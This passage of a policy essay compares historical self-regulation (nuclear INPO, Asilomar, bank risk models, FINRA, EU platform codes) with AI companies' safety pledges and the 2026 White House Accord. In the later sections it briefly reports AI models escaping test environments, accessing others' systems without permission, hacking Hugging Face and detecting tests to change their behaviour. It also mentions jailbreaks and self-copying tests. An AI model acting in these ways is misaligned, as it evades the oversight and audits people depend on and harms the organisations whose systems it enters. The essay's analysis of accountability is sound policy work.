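A second difference is that American utilities ran broadly similar reactors, so a mistake at one plant was a useful warning to others. In 1986, for example, Pate complained that Peach Bottom's operators had not trained on earlier control-rod errors at other plants. This difference seems smaller to the extent that leading AI developers also build similar systems, since their models can share dangerous behaviours and one company's discovery could help the rest. But INPO's inspectors could also draw on long experience of well-run plants. Nobody has comparable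 experience of running a safe frontier AI lab, and new models can make a test obsolete before inspectors agree on how to grade it.

The lack of a strong regulator is harder to overcome. INPO had the NRC behind it from the start, and at Peach Bottom, INPO's criticism led to dismissals only after the NRC had closed the plant. Omarova reports a broad consensus that self-regulation needs a formal framework of government regulation and enforcement. Proponents of an INPO for AI mostly agree. Simpson and colleagues include regulators in their recommendations, and Trout calls federal regulators an important check on the nuclear industry. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the White House Accord, in which six companies promised outside audits, will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

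AI has an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Trout regards as a possible beginning but very far from INPO. To become more like INPO, its members would have to let rivals' engineers inspect their labs, accept grades that other chief executives could see, and agree that a bad grade would cost them money. They would also need a way to bring in new companies. INPO began with utilities that had all just experienced Three Mile Island, and nearly half a century later it is still trying to persuade reactor start-ups that the accident's lesson applies to them.

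## Recombinant DNA, Wall Street and social media

INPO worked alongside a regulator that could shut down a plant. Biologists, investment banks and social media companies first made their promises with weaker government backing. A federal agency soon made the biologists' rules a condition of its grants, the banks could leave their supervision programme at any time, and the EU eventually tied the social media companies' promises to a law with large fines.

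### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried it most, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from animal viruses into them. No law required scientists to comply, but as far as anyone knows, they all postponed the experiments.

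In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match containment to the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed only good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed safety cabinets or sealed rooms with inward airflow. Scientists would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. They ruled out a few experiments entirely.

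The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines on this pattern in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. The scientists had relied on goodwill alone for only about two years. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he lost federal grants and had to resign as head of his division. But the guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

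Admirers of Asilomar point out that the biologists held back before any accident, whereas nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers organised only after one. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* rates Asilomar as one of the two most successful of six comparable efforts. The rules were also flexible, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines when experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than scientists had feared.

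Critics object to who made the decisions and what they left out. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and hardly anyone attended on behalf of the wider public. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. According to Loke, they acted largely to avoid regulation by outsiders. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have extended the rules to private companies, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that the public could take part without ending the research. The city paused the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them, then let them go ahead with some extra safeguards.

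Both readings seem right to me. The scientists restrained themselves, and they also kept control over which questions were asked. But they gave up less than today's AI companies would by holding back. A biologist who waited lost some months of work and perhaps a discovery, but not investors or customers. The field was also small enough for its leaders to know one another, which Loke lists among the conditions that favour self-governance. And because the feared hazard turned out to be mostly small, nobody learned whether the arrangements would have coped with a large one.

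### DNA orders and edited babies

Biologists' later attempts to govern themselves had weaker support. Companies now make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy part of a dangerous pathogen. In 2009, groups of these companies adopted standards for screening orders and customers. Loke reports that large pharmaceutical firms, which bought a lot of DNA, pressed suppliers to screen, and that four suppliers controlled 80% of the market. The US health department later published guidance that was weaker than either of the industry's two standards.

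Screening costs money and can lose sales, and a supplier outside the industry's agreements could skip it. Even suppliers that screen can miss suspicious orders. With the FBI's knowledge, researchers at MIT placed test orders that should have raised suspicion, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them.

In 2024 the US government returned to the method that had worked after Asilomar and made it a condition of federal funding that researchers buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A funding condition also doesn't cover buyers without federal grants. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a US bill in early 2026 that would also require it.

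The gene-edited babies of 2018 exposed a different weakness. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until the safety questions were answered and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway and announced the birth of twin girls that November. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none spoke out publicly. Scientists condemned him afterwards, but his punishment, three years in prison, came from a Chinese court. The summit's declaration probably influenced many researchers who valued their colleagues' good opinion, but it did not stop one who expected to become famous by ignoring it.

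### Five banks and their risk models

The largest American investment banks accepted federal supervision voluntarily. No US law gave any agency authority over their parent companies, but the EU planned to oversee their European operations unless they had an equivalent supervisor at home. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, offered to supervise the parent companies through its Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined. As SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority* explains, membership let them avoid EU oversight.

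Membership also let the banks' brokerage subsidiaries use their own risk models to calculate their required capital. Capital is the owners' stake in a firm, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. A typical model estimated value at risk, such as the loss a bank would exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The bank derived this figure largely from past prices, so several calm years made its portfolio look safer and reduced its required capital. The SEC reviewed the models, but the banks built them and gained from low estimates of risk.

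By late September 2008 none of the five was still an independent investment bank under the programme. JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme. In the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme from the start.

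That verdict, which opponents of voluntary AI commitments could quote, understates the SEC's own failures. The agency's inspector general found that its staff had noticed warning signs at Bear Stearns, including high leverage and a heavy concentration in mortgage securities, and had not made the bank reduce them. Bear Stearns still met the programme's capital requirements when it collapsed. Cox also acknowledged in SEC testimony that the programme had borrowed its measures of capital from commercial banking, where they had similarly bad results even though banks could not opt out of supervision. Making the SEC's programme compulsory would have given its staff more authority, but not a better way to measure risk.

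Many people blame the crisis more directly on the 2004 rules. Critics, including a former SEC official, said the rules had abolished a limit on leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its capital, and let the banks raise their leverage from about 12 to 1 to more than 30 to 1. At 30 to 1, a fall of just over 3% in the value of the assets wipes out the capital. Leverage did rise at all five banks between 2004 and 2007.

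But the 12-to-1 limit had never applied to the parent companies, whose leverage the critics were quoting, and the large brokerage subsidiaries had long used a different test. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, also found that several of the banks had been more leveraged in 1998 than in 2006. So the SEC did not simply remove a cap on the banks' leverage. The new rules may still have encouraged some extra borrowing by reducing the capital that the subsidiaries had to hold, and supervisors certainly failed to prevent it.

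Under AI safety frameworks, each company similarly tests its own models and judges the results. Just as a low estimate of risk let a bank hold less capital, a reassuring test result lets an AI company release its model sooner. These incentives can bias assessments even when nobody cheats, because people naturally look harder for errors in results they don't like.

In some ways, AI companies have a harder job than banks had. Banks could compare their models' predictions with actual losses every trading day, but Cox testified that the models had not allowed for a mortgage collapse like the one that happened. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and a test that finds no dangerous capability may be a poor test. Careful work inside each company can also miss dangers that arise between companies, according to an INSEAD Knowledge article on lessons from finance for tech. For example, one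 bank can sell its assets to raise cash, but if every bank tries at once, prices collapse.

### A FINRA for AI

Many of those who now want to copy financial regulation for AI have a different institution in mind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The SEC oversees FINRA, approves its rules and can change them. American brokerage firms must belong to FINRA, which can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the business. They can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

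In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI equivalent of FINRA that industry would fund, with independent technical experts reviewing models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator reporting to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, are usually bitter rivals, but both praised Hassabis's proposal.

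Mark Thomas makes the fullest case in two articles for the legal website Lawfare. In the first, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), he argues that compulsory membership would end the race to cut corners, because a lab that invested in safety would know that its rivals had to do the same. An industry body could also hire engineers at market salaries and update tests much faster than Congress can pass laws. In the two-lab game, his proposal would raise both the chance of catching a breach and how much a lab would lose if caught.

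Thomas worked out the details in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Members would initially be developers with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations. Staff would audit the whole process from choosing data to monitoring a released model, and even models for a company's internal use would have to pass safety tests. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A supervising agency, built out of the government's existing AI testing centre, could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write one itself if the industry's response was inadequate. This power would address one of the main worries about self-regulation, that an industry writes one set of tolerable rules and then stops.

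FINRA's record gives some reason for caution. In 2021 it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". Fortune (2026) reports that it applied the label to no firm in the first year, while a consulting firm, SLCG, counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that sue over securities, so it is not neutral, but the gap is large. Thomas acknowledges failures too, including Bernie Madoff's long-running fraud, and argues that watching about a dozen AI companies would be easier than watching more than 3,000 brokerages. It might also be harder, because each of the dozen would matter far more to the body's budget, staff and political standing. Thomas later proposed charging the providers of computing power instead of the labs, to try to dilute that influence.

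The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that such a body would not stay private for long. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted stock exchanges to govern themselves while government kept a shotgun "behind the door". After decades of disappointing results, Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control in 1975. The Constitution also requires public officials to stay in charge when Congress gives a private body coercive power. A private AI regulator that could block a model worth billions would need close federal supervision, and the approvals and appeals could make it as slow as the agency it was meant to improve on.

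Cato instead proposes several specialist bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject, such as the health department for biological risks. These bodies would test and audit models, but the government would either decide whether to suspend or exclude a company or review the bodies' decisions before they took effect. This would reduce the power of any one private body. However, no existing agency regulates the risk of people losing control of an AI system, so the proposal is poorly suited to that risk. A general-purpose model might also need to satisfy several bodies before release.

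Graham Steele, a senior fellow at the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, worries more about private power than federal control. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), he warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes him accepting self-regulation as "a small part of a broader regulatory framework". In *Fear Itself* (2026), his colleague Elizabeth Wilkins argues that workers and civil society should also have a say.

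In response to the worry about established companies, Thomas argues that the cost of following the rules would hardly deter newcomers, since training a leading model already costs billions. This is a fair answer about fees and paperwork, but it doesn't address the content of the rules. Established labs could favour tests that suit their own methods, and a newcomer with a different approach would have little influence over those tests. Independent board members would help only if they knew enough to notice that the tests favoured established labs.

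All of these proposals need the government to hold the final power to punish, and Thomas's needs a new law. In the meantime, Thomas suggests that the government could buy AI only from companies that follow approved standards. This resembles the NIH's use of grants after Asilomar, but AI companies could refuse more easily because they have many other customers. The White House Accord does not create a body like FINRA. Wheeler (2026) complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves the companies to define the scope of their own oversight.

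### The EU's platform codes

The EU has gone further than the United States in making technology companies' voluntary promises enforceable. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove posts where necessary. Civil society groups across Europe checked compliance by reporting posts and recording how the companies responded. The companies removed 28% of the reported posts in the first round, in late 2016, and 72% in early 2019. The rate fell to about 64% in 2022.

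These figures are better evidence than most voluntary schemes produce, because outsiders collected them by the same basic method each time. They don't measure what share of all hate speech the companies removed, or how many lawful posts they took down by mistake. The threat of regulation may explain some of the early improvement. In 2017 Germany passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that mishandled complaints about illegal content. But the later decline happened while the EU was writing and adopting a much broader law, so the threat cannot have been the only influence.

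A separate code on disinformation began in October 2018, with Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla among the first signatories. They promised, among other things, to close fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent, but they reported on their own progress. In 2020 the Commission found that it lacked the consistent definitions and measures it needed to judge the results. A stronger code followed in 2022, with more detailed reporting. Twitter, later renamed X, withdrew in May 2023 under Elon Musk's ownership, and the code contained no penalty for leaving.

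The Digital Services Act changed this by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create and to submit to yearly outside audits, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches. In 2025 the EU brought both codes into this system. Joining is still voluntary, but auditors now check whether signatories keep their commitments, and the Commission can consider an unexplained refusal to join when judging whether a platform has broken the law. Of the schemes in this section, this one comes closest to meta-regulation. X joined the revised hate speech code but stayed out of the disinformation code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the Act itself for transparency failures, including its misleading blue checkmarks.

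Enforcement also had a drawback. In January 2025, before the disinformation code came under the law, Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. A company that expects someone to check its promises may keep them more carefully, or it may promise less. If AI safety frameworks become enforceable, some companies could respond by writing weaker ones, unless the law sets a minimum.

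### The Munich accord

Companies made a more direct promise about AI at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, before elections in many countries. Twenty companies initially signed an accord against deceptive AI-generated election content, and the number eventually rose to 27. They made eight commitments, including to develop ways of identifying such content, assess the risks of their models, respond to fakes on their platforms, and tell the public what they were doing. PBS reported at the time that the vague commitments and lack of binding requirements probably helped attract such a varied group.

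A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, assessed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, the accord's own website, and a request from the Brennan Center. Warner's letter drew some information from 85% of the companies, but each of the other two drew responses from fewer than half. Only 12 companies replied to the Brennan Center. On average, the reports covered about two-thirds of the eight commitments. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research reported all three times.

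This is a poor record for companies that had promised transparency, but the ratings mostly measure what the companies reported. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an appendix on its methods, explains that the center accepted the companies' claims without checking them and gave its lowest rating when a company provided no information. Anthropic received that rating for public education because its letter to Warner covered only the other seven commitments. A company's score could therefore be lower or higher than its work deserved, depending on how much it reported. The accord gave outsiders no way to tell when this had happened, since it had neither independent audits nor agreed measures of success.

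The elections don't show whether the accord made a difference. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election, and Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gives the labs part of the credit. They may deserve some of it, but campaigns may also have found the fakes less useful than people feared, and voters may have been hard to persuade. If so, the elections would have gone much the same way without the accord.

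## How AI safety pledges have fared since 2023

Outsiders have examined the broader AI safety pledges more closely than the Munich accord. Companies have published a great deal and started many of the programmes they promised, but they have a poor record of keeping the promises most likely to slow them down.

### Scoring the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 pledges, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

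The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Those 11 may still have protected their models. Companies have good reason not to publish details that could help thieves, and as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they did. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. Like the Brennan Center's ratings, the scores could also be too generous.

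It is even harder to tell what the pledges changed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, and early signatories tended to outscore later ones. Those companies may have taken the pledges more seriously, but they also had the most powerful models to test and plenty of staff to write about the tests. They might have published much the same documents without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can look for changes the pledges led to.

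A company can also keep a promise without doing much. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, as promised, but their schemes excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman also saw no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, which the pledges specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

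### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The main Seoul promise was easier to check because it required companies to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten of the 16 original signatories met the deadline, if a draft counts. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google and Naver followed in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published in the days before the summit. xAI released a draft in those same days and promised a final version within three months, but took until August.

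METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of these frameworks. In March 2025 it included none from the other six signatories: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The rush before the summit suggests that a public deadline influenced companies that cared about their reputation there. But publishing a framework is much easier than following one, and these six missed the deadline without any penalty.

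### OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made one of the most expensive promises in July 2023, when it created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work and said that it never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1–2%, according to Tech Brew.

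The wording of the promise was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect equal yearly shares or very little until a large final share. OpenAI was also acquiring more chips, so a fifth of its 2023 computing power would have become a smaller share of the total. But a plan to deliver most of it in the fourth year would have been of little use to the team, which lasted less than a year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Unless it gave comparable resources to similar work elsewhere, it broke this promise.

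Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, publicly thanked Leike and said OpenAI would emphasize testing models in development over theoretical work about future ones. Their response explains a change in research strategy, but not why the team got so little computing power while it existed.

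Competition between AI companies probably contributed, because chips used for safety research cannot train or run products at the same time. Internal politics may have contributed too. Some of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to fire Altman in a failed boardroom coup, although one said the trouble had started earlier.

The public learned about this only because staff talked to a journalist. At the time, people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back their equity if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would fix it. In the two-lab game, such an agreement lowers *p*, the chance that a company faces consequences for breaking its word.

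### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The Seoul pledges allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, so adding this clause was not a breach. However, the clause gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether its conditions are met.

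Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The new version replaced this requirement with promises that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic justified the change as a response to competition.

Anthropic (2026) also blamed the difficulty of testing. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Anthropic added that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments, which had lost interest in safety rules. It could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but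 it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken commitment. That seems too strong if it means that Anthropic failed to pause when its rules required it. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the situation the company feared, in which one developer pauses and the others race ahead, had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore revised its promise in anticipation of a race, as OpenAI had done with its clause about rivals.

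Critics still reasonably object that the old promise was valuable mainly because Anthropic was supposed to keep it under competitive pressure, yet the company withdrew it as that pressure grew. Rivals and governments can't rely on a promise if a company can withdraw it just before it becomes expensive to keep.

In exchange, outsiders gained better ways to check on the company. Anthropic now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to have an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. Its decision in November to pause the general release of new advanced models shows that it was still willing to hold back after dropping the pledge.

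### Prototypes for law

Company leaders often describe voluntary commitments as prototypes for regulation. At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called scaling policies prototypes and said they were not a substitute for law. If commitments do serve as prototypes, it matters less that some early promises were vague or short-lived, because lawmakers could learn from them and make the useful parts compulsory.

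Lawmakers have made some voluntary AI safety commitments mandatory. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply, which includes writing a safety framework. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must still meet the Act's requirements.

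| Law | When penalties can begin | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision to release a model, although the publicity or a court case might. The EU's maximum is more serious, since a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined $1.5 billion.

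SB 53 also falls short of enforced self-regulation, because no agency has to approve a company's framework. The company can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law also may not cover everything a company has promised. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a promise in its better-known scaling policy may remain voluntary.

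Officials have had little time to enforce these laws, but an early dispute suggests that enforcement could be hard because companies write their own safety frameworks and can benefit from ambiguous wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

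Private lawsuits may add some pressure. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over an AI hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs rely mainly on a California computer-fraud law that predates all the AI pledges.

### Ethics-washing and capture

Critics call the pledges ethics-washing, a show of good behaviour intended to discourage regulation. They also worry about capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Wheeler writes that "power does not regulate itself" and wants democratic institutions to write the rules.

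The companies' lobbying gives this view some support. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made safety plans and outside audits compulsory, months after signing the Seoul pledges. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting state requirements if they signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. This is good evidence that at least one company wanted voluntary agreements to substitute for state rules. New York's legislature approved a bill with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. After the industry lobbied against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the fines down to a tenth of those amounts.

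But lobbying against a bill doesn't show that pledges displaced it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, not that the companies' promises had made it unnecessary. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. California, New York and the EU all passed laws after the companies had begun making pledges. Congress has not, but it has struggled to pass technology laws for years and might not have acted even without the pledges.

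Regulatory capture is harder to rule out. When a law borrows from companies' safety frameworks, supporters can call the frameworks successful prototypes, while critics can say the industry wrote its own rules. One test is whether the law requires anything companies had not already volunteered. SB 53 does, since it adds incident reporting, whistleblower protections and fines, but it leaves the most important decision, how much risk is too much, largely to the companies. Neither view therefore fits the record perfectly. The pledges did not prevent regulation, but they seem to have influenced how demanding it was.

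At a G7 meeting in 2026, AI executives offered to help write international standards through which they would share some oversight with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society join the process and the resulting standards are enforceable.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 followed a series of incidents in which AI models got out of test environments or accessed other organisations' systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX's AI division) signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 pledges, did not.

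*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether a model hacks systems without permission. An internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company acts on them.

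The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No deadline applies to the auditors' actual work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

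This is an improvement on the 2023 pledges, which mentioned no auditors or dates. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to see whether the audit is any good. INPO showed its grades to executives of rival companies, whereas these auditors will report to the board of the company they audit. They also face a technical problem that nuclear inspectors do not. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. An auditor could have full access to a model and still reach the wrong conclusion.

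Companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission might still have some power over broken promises, since it can act against companies that deceive consumers. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the 2023 pledges would produce records the commission could use. But Duball noted that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

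Experts disagree about how much the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI matters. In a Cato Institute article, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Wheeler, writing for Brookings, and the Atlantic Council are less satisfied, and the council wants binding enforcement or federal oversight. The record of earlier pledges supports the Atlantic Council's view more than Londono's, because companies have kept visible promises, such as publishing a framework, better than expensive ones that only insiders could check.

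The signatories also read the accord differently from some of Trump's allies. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, and Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", according to Basu. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" and treated the matter as largely settled. If companies believe Sacks, they have less reason to fear that breaking the accord will lead to stricter rules.

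Public opinion could make that fear more realistic. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose speed. The result is more convincing because the question mentioned that rules could slow development, but it doesn't show whether people would change their vote over the issue.

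So far, this support has not persuaded federal leaders to legislate. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made the House's earlier ideas for AI laws obsolete. For now, American companies have more reason to worry about regulation by California, New York and the European Union than by Congress.
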